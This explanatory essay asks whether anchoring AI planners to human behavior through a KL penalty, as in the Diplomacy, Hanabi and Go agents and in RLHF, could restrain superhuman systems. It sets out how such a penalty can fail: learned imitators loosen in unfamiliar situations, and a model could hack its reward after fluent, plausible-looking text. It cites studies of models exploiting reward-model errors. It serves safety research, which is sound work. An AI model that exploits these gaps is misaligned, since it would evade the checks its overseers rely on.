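# Does anchoring powerful planners to human behavior work outside games?

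## How a planner is anchored to human behavior

Anchoring makes an AI system pursue a goal while staying close to how people behave. Designers give the system a score to maximize, then subtract a penalty that grows as its behavior departs from a model of human behavior. In the early 2020s, researchers at Meta AI and several universities built game-playing agents this way for chess, Go, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. The agents became stronger while staying predictable to people. Makers of chatbots use a penalty of the same form in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce the answers people prefer.

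The method interests safety researchers because a system that plans much better than people may find unintended ways to score well, some of which could cause serious harm. If a penalty can keep a game agent's play close to human play as the agent gets stronger, a similar penalty might keep a far more capable system's behavior close to human conduct outside games. Researchers disagree about whether it would, and much of the disagreement is about what the penalty measures.

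### Policies and planners

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In a given position, a chess policy might put 60% on one move, 30% on another and spread the rest over the remaining legal moves. A language model is also a policy, because it gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

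Developers train an imitation policy to predict what humans did. They show a neural network each position from a large collection of recorded games and adjust it to put more probability on the moves the players made. The trained network plays in a recognizably human way, but in games that demand deep planning it tends to play worse than the experts it copies.

A planner estimates the consequences of possible actions and favors the actions that score best. Some planners do this at the moment of choice, by searching through possible continuations. Others do it in advance through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. Planners that learn by playing against copies of themselves have reached superhuman strength in chess and Go, but they also tend to play in ways that people find alien (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like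 Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*). Playing this way does no harm against an opponent, but it is a serious problem when the planner has to share a task with people.

An anchored planner still looks for high-scoring actions, but it is penalized for departing from an anchor policy, written τ, which is often an imitation policy. To set the penalty, the designers need to measure how far the planner's policy is from τ.

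### KL divergence

The usual number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a planner with policy π and an anchor τ, in a single situation, it is

KL(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

To calculate the divergence, we divide the planner's probability for each action by the anchor's, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each action by the planner's probability. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

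A planner that always takes an action to which the anchor gives even odds has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the anchor. If the anchor would take that action one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9 nats, and at one time in a million it is 13.8. The divergence therefore rises only with the logarithm of the action's rarity, and becomes infinite only if the anchor gives the action no probability at all. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) also interpret the divergence as the amount of evidence that someone watching the planner's actions should expect to collect that the planner, rather than the anchor, produced them.

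KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. KL(π‖τ) is large when the planner π puts substantial probability on actions to which the anchor τ assigns low probability. KL(τ‖π), which averages over the anchor's actions, is large when the planner rarely takes actions that the anchor takes often. Different papers use "reverse KL" for opposite orders. "KL divergence" without further comment means the planner-first order, KL(planner‖anchor).

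### The anchored objective and its solution

The anchored planner maximizes

expected reward − λ · KL(planner‖anchor)

where λ, the penalty weight, is the price in reward of one nat of departure. (Papers on language models mostly write β.) A high λ keeps the planner near the anchor, and a λ of zero gives an ordinary reward maximizer.

This problem has an exact solution. If u(a) is the reward that the planner expects from action a, the best policy is

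planner(a) = τ(a) · exp( u(a)/λ ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives it in a few steps:

- Write the objective as an average over the planner's actions of u(a) − λ · ln(π(a)/τ(a)).
- Divide by −λ. Maximizing the objective is now the same as minimizing the average of ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − u(a)/λ.
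- Move the reward inside the logarithm, which gives ln( π(a) / [τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)] ). The term in square brackets does not add up to one over all actions, so divide it by its total, Z. This changes the objective only by a constant, ln Z, which does not depend on π.
- What remains is the KL divergence between the planner and the reweighted anchor. Its minimum is zero, and it reaches zero only when the two are equal.

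In a later lecture, Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". It is the anchor with each action's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then renormalized. An action with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero, whatever its reward. Since λ enters only through u(a)/λ, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so whether a given λ is strict or lenient depends on the scale of the rewards.

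Take a planner with two options. The ordinary action has anchor probability 0.999 and value 0.5, and the rare action has anchor probability 0.001 and value 1.0. The formula gives:

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of the rare action | KL divergence (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165% | 0.0002 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.565 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 6.9 | 1.000 |

The size of the penalty explains the pattern. Always taking the rare action gains half a point of reward but moves the planner 6.9 nats from the anchor. At λ = 1 the penalty for that is 6.9 points, so the planner stays close to the anchor. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.07 points, so the anchor has almost no effect. The change between these values is steep. The two actions become equally likely at a λ of about 0.072, and at 0.05, half the value in the table's middle row, the rare action has a probability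 of 96%.

Planners for real games apply this formula with estimated values. The Hanabi agent in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) estimates each action's future score by search, then weighs it against the anchor as above. Diplomacy is harder because seven players move at once and the value of a move depends on what the others do. piKL, the algorithm Jacob and colleagues devised for Diplomacy, simulates the turn repeatedly. In each round, every simulated player adjusts its policy to the others' moves, subject to the penalty for leaving its own anchor. The planner then plays its average policy over all the rounds.

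Monte Carlo tree search, the search method used in DeepMind's AlphaZero, also contains an anchor, although its designers devised it by hand. The search starts from a prior policy and uses its simulations on moves that have a high estimated value, or a high prior probability and few visits so far. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the resulting share of visits approximates the solution to an anchored objective whose penalty weight shrinks as the search runs longer. If the prior is replaced with a human imitation policy, the search stays near human play.

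The penalty implicit in tree search, however, is KL(anchor‖planner), which has the opposite order. This can matter because the anchor-first order mainly penalizes neglecting what people usually do, and penalizes adding something they almost never do much less. In the two-action example at λ = 0.1, the rare action has a probability of about 80% with this order, instead of 13%. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical for their purposes.

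### The same formula in RLHF

RLHF came to language models in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The method starts with a pretrained language model that writes several responses to the same prompt. People pick the best one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each response y a score r(y). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize

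r(y) − λ · ln( π(y) / τ(y) )

where τ is the original language model. Averaged over the responses that the trained model writes, the second term is λ times the KL divergence, so this is the anchored objective again, with a whole response as the action. Ziegler and colleagues give the same solution, the original model's probability times exp(r/λ). In some runs they adjusted λ during training to hold the divergence at a target, 6 or 10 nats for a continuation of about 24 tokens. Ten nats is what it would cost to always write a continuation that the original model produces once in 22,000 tries.

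*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The anchor is the prior, the factor exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. The paper argues that the penalty would matter even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

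The algorithms overlap too. *The Consensus Game* (2023) treats text generation as a game between a generator and a discriminator, both drawn from a language model, and uses piKL to find answers they agree on while keeping both close to their initial policies.

Still, the match is only in form. The rules of Diplomacy settle who won, whereas a reward model provides a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. The anchors also differ, since a Diplomacy anchor imitates players choosing moves, while a pretrained language model imitates text, only some of which records people deciding what to do. Finally, the formula describes the result of perfect RLHF training, which actual training does not reach.

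Not every current language model has such an anchor either. Most RLHF implementations still include the penalty, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* (2026) that it is disappearing from recipes for models that use tools over many steps. GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models without a reference policy. Many of these recipes use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Lambert considers these much less prone to exploitation than reward models.

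### What the anchor is for

People add this penalty for at least three reasons, and the formula looks the same in each case.

One purpose of anchoring is to predict people and coordinate with them. Where a task has many workable conventions, a planner that learns alone may settle on one that no human uses. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest case. Agents that learned to communicate from scratch, with no human data, would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Jacob and colleagues mention a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom rather than its own solution to the problem. In such tasks, whether an action is good depends partly on how people behave, so the anchor gives the planner information it needs to succeed.

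Another reason is to keep training stable and exploration useful. DeepMind penalized AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, for departing from a policy trained on human games, in order to guide its exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses the penalty partly to stop a language model from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Hu and colleagues also use it to keep a Hanabi agent from learning odd moves that work with its simulated partner but would confuse a human one. The anchor keeps a planner close to the data its estimates are based on, where those estimates are most reliable.

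The remaining reason is to prevent harmful actions. RLHF has had a mild version of this from the start, since both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep the language model's outputs within the range where the reward model's scores mean something. A 2026 paper on robust training methods, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the penalty a last-resort hedge in this role: it limits how much damage a wrong reward can do, but does not repair the reward. Cohen and colleagues state the more ambitious hope. If a trusted policy would almost never cause some terrible outcome, a planner with a small enough divergence from that policy will almost never cause it either. (They go on to argue that this breaks down when the anchor is only a learned prediction of the trusted policy.)

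The game studies pursued the first two aims by trying to build agents that win, that people can predict, and that work well with human partners. Whether their success carries over to superhuman planners in the open world is a question about the third aim, preventing catastrophe, which requires a different test. A good partner has to resemble people in most of its choices, and an occasional strange move does little damage, but preventing catastrophe depends on what the strange moves are. In the two-action example, the rare action's value of 1.0 might reflect a brilliant idea that few people would have or an error in the score that makes a disaster look attractive. The formula gives the action a probability of 13% at λ = 0.1 in both cases.

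## What the game experiments tested and found

Most of the evidence from games comes from four papers published in 2021 and 2022. The researchers usually measure how humanlike an agent is by its prediction accuracy, which is how often its most probable move matches the one a person made in recorded games that the agent did not train on. They measure strength by having agents play one another and, in three of the papers, play with people.

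### Chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues began with imitation policies that predicted human moves as well as any available. For chess they used Maia, a set of neural networks that other researchers had trained on games from the website Lichess, with about ten million games for each band of player ratings. For Go they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. They then added Monte Carlo tree search, using the imitation policy as its prior and simulating at most 50 continuations per move.

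One search setting controls how strongly the prior constrains the search, much as λ does. The table lists results from the strongest anchor to the weakest. The chess results are for the Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999. The strength columns are based on 1,000 games per setting against the imitation policy without search, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Anchor setting | Chess: accuracy | Chess: win rate | Go: accuracy | Go: win rate |
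|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

A moderate anchor gave the best predictions of human play in both games. The gains were small, about one point in chess and less in Go, but well beyond the standard error of roughly 0.1 points. Weakening the anchor further made the agents stronger but less humanlike, and at a setting of 0.5 both predicted people worse than their imitation policies did. At a setting of 1, each agent had a win rate above 90% and still predicted people slightly better than its imitation policy.

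Searching for winning moves makes an agent play more like a human, probably because people search too. The best setting improved accuracy in predicting moves by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. For the 1900 group, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2 points in the slowest games. Strong players plan more when they have time to think, and an imitation policy that never looks ahead misses some of that planning. The improvement therefore depends on the people in the data pursuing the same goal as the planner, which is to win.

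Even with a shared goal, strong play can look quite unlike human play. Jacob and colleagues also tested KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, trained by reinforcement learning without a human anchor. Three of its networks, ranging from upper-amateur to superhuman strength, matched the professionals' moves only 35% to 43% of the time.

The win rates are less impressive than they look because the imitation policies are weak opponents. The strongest Maia network plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitates. On the Elo rating scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. A 92% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 430 points, so the search may have done little more than raise the policy to the level of the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues did not test these agents against people, and their results do not show that either agent was superhuman.

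### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. A player who controls 18 wins, but hardly anyone gets there without help from other players. The "no-press" version bans messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their orders. If nobody wins, the players split the score according to the squares of their center counts. Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3% each.

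For this game, Jacob and colleagues built an agent that looks one turn ahead. It draws up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy, estimates their results with a network trained on human games, and runs piKL to choose among the actions. The researchers measured the agent's accuracy on 226 human games, and its strength in about 700 games per setting against six copies of the imitation policy.

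With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 21.1%, which the paper describes as 1.4 times the imitation policy's score. Lowering the penalty raised the score to 44.2% at 0.01 and 52.7% at 0.001, but at 0.0001 the score fell to 49.7%. The same algorithm without an anchor scored 46.5%. The agent with λ at 0.001 also predicted people about 6% better than the unanchored one did.

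In Diplomacy, a light anchor was better than none on both measures, whereas in chess and Go the anchor always made play somewhat weaker. Jacob and colleagues suggest that it helps in Diplomacy because an agent does better among humanlike players if its own model of play is humanlike. In a mixed pool of eight agents, some humanlike and some not, the advantage over unanchored search shrank to 1.6 points (32.9% against 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points).

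Two details of the design affect how well this result generalizes. In piKL, the same λ applies to the agent's own policy and to its predictions of the other six players, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the agent gained by playing more like a person or by expecting others to. Also, the "unanchored" agent still chose from a shortlist of actions that had high probability under the imitation policy. Agents that learned their policies through self-play were much further from human play. DORA, which was trained from scratch, matched human orders 29.1% of the time, and a variant that started from human data matched them 37.8% of the time.

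### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues used the anchor in training as well as search. Their agent, Diplodocus, starts from networks trained on about 46,000 online games and then plays against itself, running anchored search for every player on every turn. Its networks learn from the results, while the anchor stays fixed at the original imitation policy. They also replaced the single λ with a range. Each simulated player draws a λ at random, so the agent models some players who stick to common human moves and others who depart from them when they expect a better result. They trained one version, Diplodocus-High, with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and another, Diplodocus-Low, with values of 0.0001 and 0.1.

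Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The players knew that one of the seven was an AI but not which one, and the researchers paid them by the hour rather than by results to discourage collusion. The contractor running the games mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so too early. Two other agents, DORA and BRBot, also took part. BRBot had learned by playing against the human imitation policy, with no penalty on its own moves.

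| Agent | Games | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, both human and AI, who played at least five games. A person who averaged 25% over 13 games came second. The ranking excludes two people with higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, because one played only two games and the other played one.

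Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament's error margins are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or to clearly separate it from BRBot. They conclude that it plays at least at expert level among this group. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is clearer, at nearly three standard errors, and supports the claim that an agent trained by self-play alone does badly with people in a game that requires cooperation. DORA is a capable planner, since the same method reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

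### Hanabi and CICERO

In Hanabi, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and the pair has a limited number of hints to help them work out what to play. Jacob and colleagues found that unanchored search matched human moves only 25% of the time, compared with 64% for an imitation policy and 62% for anchored search with λ at 2 (on a reward scale about 50 points wide). Two anchored agents playing together scored 21.6 out of a possible 25, compared with 20.2 for two unanchored searchers and 8.8 for two copies of the imitation policy. The unanchored searchers probably lose points because each one assumes that its partner is following the imitation policy, and an anchor makes that assumption more accurate.

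Hu and colleagues tested a more elaborate version with human partners. Each of 56 players of mixed ability played with a human expert, the anchored agent and a baseline agent, without knowing which partner was which. The baseline agent had trained against a human imitation policy with no penalty. Teams scored 17.18 on average with the anchored agent, 16.73 with the baseline and 14.54 with the human experts. The difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error. Expert players still scored best with human experts, averaging 23.14, compared with 19.29 with the anchored agent.

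In a second experiment, expert players alternated between the two agents for a little over a hundred games each. Their average score was 22.23 with the anchored agent and 21.21 with the baseline, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.097). The evidence for anchoring an agent's own moves is therefore weaker with human partners than in simulation. Both agents in these experiments had human data to learn from, which seems to account for most of their success.

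Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), took the method to the full game, in which players negotiate through private messages. Their agent, CICERO, joins a planner to a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 games. The planner predicts what each player will do, using an anchor that takes the conversation so far into account. It then picks CICERO's own action and passes its plans to the language model, which writes messages to match. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away. (The designers also tried to keep CICERO largely honest with its partners.)

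CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told they were facing an AI in those games. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five games. This is the most open-ended of the game results, because the agent had to understand free-form language and keep allies over many turns. However, each turn lasted five minutes, and the designers suspect that the time pressure helped CICERO's occasional mistakes pass as human ones.

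### What the scores leave out

None of the four papers measured harm. There was no reason to, since the worst an agent can do in these games is lose or make its partner lose. Any conclusion about safety therefore has to rest on prediction accuracy, which is weak evidence about rare events.

Suppose an agent plays exactly like the Maia policy, except that in every position it gives a 1% probability to some move that no person would make. Its most probable move is almost always unchanged, so its accuracy stays about the same. In a game where it makes 40 moves, it has a one-in-three chance of playing at least one such move.

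Cross-entropy, a finer measure, is not much better at detecting rare inhuman moves. Jacob and colleagues calculated it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability an agent gives to each move people made. In chess, anchored search improved it from 1.440 to 1.418 nats. The extra 1% of inhuman moves would worsen it by only 0.01 nats, less than half of that gain. An agent could therefore beat the imitation policy on both measures and still, in a third of its games, make a move no human would make. There is no evidence that the chess agent did this, but the tests would not have shown it.

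The accuracy figures also come from positions that people reached. An agent that plays its own moves will steer some games into positions people seldom reach, and the tests do not measure how humanlike its play is there.

### How much the penalty restrained Diplodocus

If the measurements cannot rule out rare departures, perhaps the mathematics can. There is a simple bound on how far an anchored planner can move. A planner that copies its anchor exactly pays no penalty. The best anchored policy has to do at least as well as that copy, so it can never pay more in penalty than it gains in reward, and it cannot gain more than the full range of possible rewards. Dividing by λ gives

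KL(planner‖anchor) ≤ (reward range) / λ

Jacob and colleagues proved that piKL approaches this limit or stays below it as the number of simulated rounds grows. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so the limit is 1/λ nats per turn.

The table lists this bound alongside a more practical figure. The last column shows how many percentage points more than the usual action a rare action must score for the planner to be equally likely to choose either, if the rare action is a million times less likely under the anchor. By the formula for the anchored policy, this is λ times the natural logarithm of a million, or 13.8λ.

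| λ | Use in Diplomacy | Bound (nats) | Extra score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Jacob and colleagues' most humanlike agent | 10 | 138 points (impossible) |
| 0.01 | Diplodocus, first turn | 100 | 14 points |
| 0.001 | Jacob and colleagues' highest-scoring agent | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 0.0001 | Diplodocus, all later turns | 10,000 | 0.14 points |

After the opening turn, both Diplodocus agents choose their own moves with λ at 0.0001. The resulting bound of 10,000 nats on divergence from the anchor excludes no actions of interest, since even choosing an action that the anchor gives one chance in a million produces a divergence of only 13.8 nats. The penalty for that action is about 0.14 percentage points of expected score, and errors in the agent's value estimates could easily be larger, so the penalty mostly breaks ties between actions of nearly equal value.

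Diplodocus probably stays far below this upper bound. Like the earlier agent, it searches over a shortlist of up to 30 actions, which now comes from a network trained through anchored self-play. It cannot choose an action outside the shortlist, however well that action would score. The shortlist may restrain Diplodocus more than the penalty does, but the proof does not cover the shortlist's effect.

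### Prediction or restraint?

Bakhtin and colleagues mainly describe Diplodocus's human anchor as a way to model other people. When the agent predicts the other players, it assumes λ values from 0.0001 up to 0.1, so many of the simulated players stay close to human habits. It then plays a much less restricted policy against them. They reason that the best strategy in a cooperative setting responds well to how people behave but need not imitate them. CICERO similarly uses a λ of 0.003 for its own moves and a higher one for its predictions. Bakhtin and colleagues chose these values so that CICERO could depart from the likely human move when that move was poor.

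Taken at face value, the tournament averages suggest that most of the benefit of human data came from having realistic opponents to learn from. BRBot, which trained with a human model of the other players and no penalty on its own moves, scored ten points more than DORA, and Diplodocus-High scored four more than BRBot. The error margins are too wide to put much weight on this, and against a varied population of other agents BRBot scored only 18%, while the two Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute even that gap largely to a better model of other players, because BRBot had overfitted to an imitation policy that blunders more than people do.

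The anchor restricts the agent more in training. Diplodocus-High never trained with a λ below 0.01, so its self-play games stayed fairly close to human play, and its networks learned what positions are worth when strong, humanlike players continue from them. Bakhtin and colleagues found that anchored search did little better than unanchored search when added to networks trained only on human games, but brought a large improvement with networks trained through anchored self-play. The anchor has therefore already influenced the value estimates and the shortlist by the time the agent chooses a move, so the λ of 0.0001 understates its overall effect.

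A fairly strong penalty applies directly to the agent's own moves only on the opening turn. Bakhtin and colleagues raised λ a hundredfold there so that Diplodocus would vary its openings and choose ones that people use. This is restraint in the ordinary sense, although it wasn't meant to keep the agent from doing damage.

It is hard to say how human the rest of its play was. The paper reports that Diplodocus-High's policy network kept a high prediction accuracy throughout training, while the unanchored agents drifted away from human play. But that accuracy was measured before search, and in the tournament the agent chose its moves after searching with a λ of 0.0001. The evidence on those moves comes from three expert players, who each reviewed seven games from each agent without knowing which agent was which. Two named Diplodocus-High as the most humanlike. The third named Diplodocus-Low,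 but also said that it made some moves that were unexpected for a person and stronger than a person would play.

That last comment describes the agent the designers wanted, one that fits in with people but departs from their habits when it finds something better. For most of the game, the objective penalizes such departures very little. The tournament also had no agent that kept Diplodocus's networks and its model of the other players but dropped the penalty on its own moves. Without that comparison, we cannot say how much the penalty changed Diplodocus's play, but it was probably not much, since the penalty for a million-to-one action was only 0.14 points.

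## Three views of what the game results show

The researchers who built these agents drew no conclusions about safety from them. Whether their results support relying on an anchor to restrain a superhuman planner depends on other people's arguments, which are mostly about language models.

Those arguments support three views. The first is that anchoring is a general method that should work outside games too. The second is that an anchor learned from human data becomes too permissive in unfamiliar situations, where safety depends on it most. The third is that superhuman systems have to depart from human behavior, so developers will drop any anchor strong enough to matter. Only the second has authors who defend the whole argument. The other two combine premises from several people, some of whom would probably reject the conclusion.

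### Anchoring as a general recipe

The argument goes like this:

1. The anchored objective has the same form and the same solution in games and in language models. Korbak and colleagues explain why that solution is a sensible target for language models.
2. In chess and Go, a moderate anchor produced agents that were both stronger and more humanlike than imitation alone, as Jacob and colleagues found.
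3. Modern AI systems do fewer bizarre things than the game agents of the 2010s, perhaps because of how their training limits changes in behavior. This suggestion comes from *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.
4. An anchor should therefore keep much more powerful planners from bizarre and harmful actions as well.

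None of these writers draws the conclusion in the last step.

Korbak and colleagues interpret RLHF training as variational inference, a method statisticians use to approximate posterior distributions. In their Bayesian reading, the anchor is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

On this account, designers make two separate decisions. They choose a distribution that describes the behavior they want, and then they find a way to produce samples from it. The exponential formula is one choice among several. To stop a model from swearing, for example, they could give zero probability to any text that contains a curse word and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts alone. That works when designers can name what they want to exclude. (The hope for anchoring as a safety measure is that it also excludes disasters nobody thought to list.)

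Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF works because of the anchor rather than the pursuit of reward. Without the anchoring penalty, reinforcement learning makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent. A method that is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, but fits the model to a similar target distribution, gets results comparable to RLHF's.

If anchoring is a form of Bayesian updating, it looks less like a trick specific to board games. But this interpretation gives little help in choosing λ, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The factor exp(r/λ) equals exp(r) raised to the power 1/λ, so lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 amounts to counting the same evidence a hundred times. Diplodocus used a λ of 0.0001 for most of its moves, which amounts to counting it ten thousand times. The starting point of 1 is arbitrary because it depends on the units of reward, but repeatedly counting the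 same evidence soon leaves the prior with little influence.

The result also depends on the quality of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues point out that language models can exploit a reward model's errors, and that human raters often disagree. In two RLHF projects they cite, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

The LessWrong post opens with a thought experiment about a device that can make any chosen outcome happen. Its owner's mother is inside a burning building, and the owner asks for her to be out of it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The post's author thinks such failures were very common in the game agents of the 2010s and are fairly uncommon in language models. The post offers three possible reasons for the difference: the greater scale of the newer systems, their training on human text, and the objectives of modern reinforcement learning.

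The author examines the last of these by reviewing the main training methods from 1992 to 2024. Later methods increasingly limit how far each update can shift the probabilities of actions. With these limits, a model that has learned to carry grandma out through the front door will generally not blow up the building, even if it expects a high reward from it, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. The author claims only that this "lowers the propensity" for such failures, and asks whether the trend will last.

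Limiting each update is different from anchoring, though. Most of these limits apply to the change from the policy just before the update, so the reference point moves with the policy. Twelve updates of 0.01 nats each can raise an action's probability from one in a million to one half. By then the policy is 6.2 nats from where it started, and only a penalty with a fixed anchor would count the full 6.2. In practice the rise is slower, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the model tries, and it will rarely try a million-to-one action.

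Training on human text may explain more of the difference. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, argues that language models owe most of their abilities to imitating people, so their outputs still follow human patterns. By his rough estimate, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could take half of the computing power used in training and still supply only 0.01% of the information that a model learns. If that is right, current models may behave normally mostly because they began as imitators and have changed little since. Their behavior would then be weak evidence of how well a penalty holds when training pushes them much harder away from imitation. One commenter on his post takes little comfort from starting with human text, because it is so varied that it includes the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens.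 The commenter cannot predict how a system maximizing reward would use such material.

A commenter on the LessWrong post on KL divergence challenges the recipe more directly. The commenter suspects that the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, keeping a model from writing gibberish but putting little restriction on its long-term plans. A model could then still hack its reward after "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to that choice. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose the anchor would adopt some plan one time in a thousand. A model that always adopts it incurs 6.9 nats of KL divergence when it commits, and the ordinary sentences that follow from the plan may add almost nothing.

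### An anchor that loosens in new situations

Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, including that staying close enough to a trusted policy would be safe. They also show that KL divergence is safer for this purpose than total variation distance, another common measure. But they object that developers have only a model that predicts the trusted policy from examples, so the planner is penalized for departing from the model rather than from the policy itself.

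They argue from five premises:

- When the reward is imperfect, a capable agent that gets nearly the maximum reward is likely to be dangerous. At the very least, the anchor has to prevent that.
- In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor cannot rule out actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it has not seen enough to know.
- A planner that is looking for reward can find these actions and take them far more often than the predictor would.
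- Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can specify them.
- A careful predictor prefers simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

They conclude that a KL penalty toward such a predictor does not reliably control an advanced agent. They prove a version of this for an idealized predictor, and an experiment with a language model supports parts of the argument.

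KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training an imitation policy makes KL(people‖imitation) small, and the penalty limits KL(planner‖imitation), but together they put no limit on KL(planner‖people), which safety depends on. Suppose people never take a certain action in some situation, and an imitation policy gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation policy is still an excellent predictor, since KL(people‖imitation) is only 0.001 nats. A planner that always takes the action has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitation policy, which a moderate penalty might well allow, but its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

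If this argument is right, the board games were an easy case. Their rules never change, human data was plentiful, and the accuracy tests covered only positions that people had reached. An imitation policy could do well on all of these tests and still be permissive in a situation unlike anything in its data. (This is an inference from the argument, since Cohen and colleagues make no claim about the game agents.)

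The weakest point is the step from an ideal predictor to a real one. Cohen and colleagues concede that their theory is about an unrealistic algorithm, and that a neural network may consider fewer possibilities than an ideal reasoner would. They reply that the ideal is just very careful probabilistic reasoning, so if it fails, we should worry about systems that come closer to it. They propose anchoring to a more pessimistic imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the demonstrator assigns, and asks for help when those models differ too much. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

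### Human behavior as a ceiling

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a leading textbook on the subject. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect AI systems to learn less and less from human data and more from the results of their own actions. An argument against strong anchors can borrow three premises from them:

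- Imitation can reproduce many human abilities, but on its own it probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields. New theorems and technologies are not in the data.
- Human ratings impose a limit too, because an agent cannot discover a better strategy if its raters fail to see the value of it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure effects in the world, such as exam results for a tutoring system or carbon dioxide levels for a climate project.
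- The best plans and ways of thinking may be quite unlike human ones.

The conclusion that developers will drop strong anchors follows only if we also assume that an anchor would block these gains and that developers will choose the gains. Silver and Sutton never discuss KL penalties, so they make neither assumption.

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and they say it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. They also suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits, and that more data from the same period would not have corrected it. People got past such ideas by testing them against the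 world, and they think agents will have to do the same.

However, going beyond human knowledge does not always require abandoning human ways of working. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes mentions a language model's recent result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the solution using concepts they already had. A planner might also reach new results through steps that each look fairly ordinary, in which case a moderate anchor would rule out less than this argument assumes.

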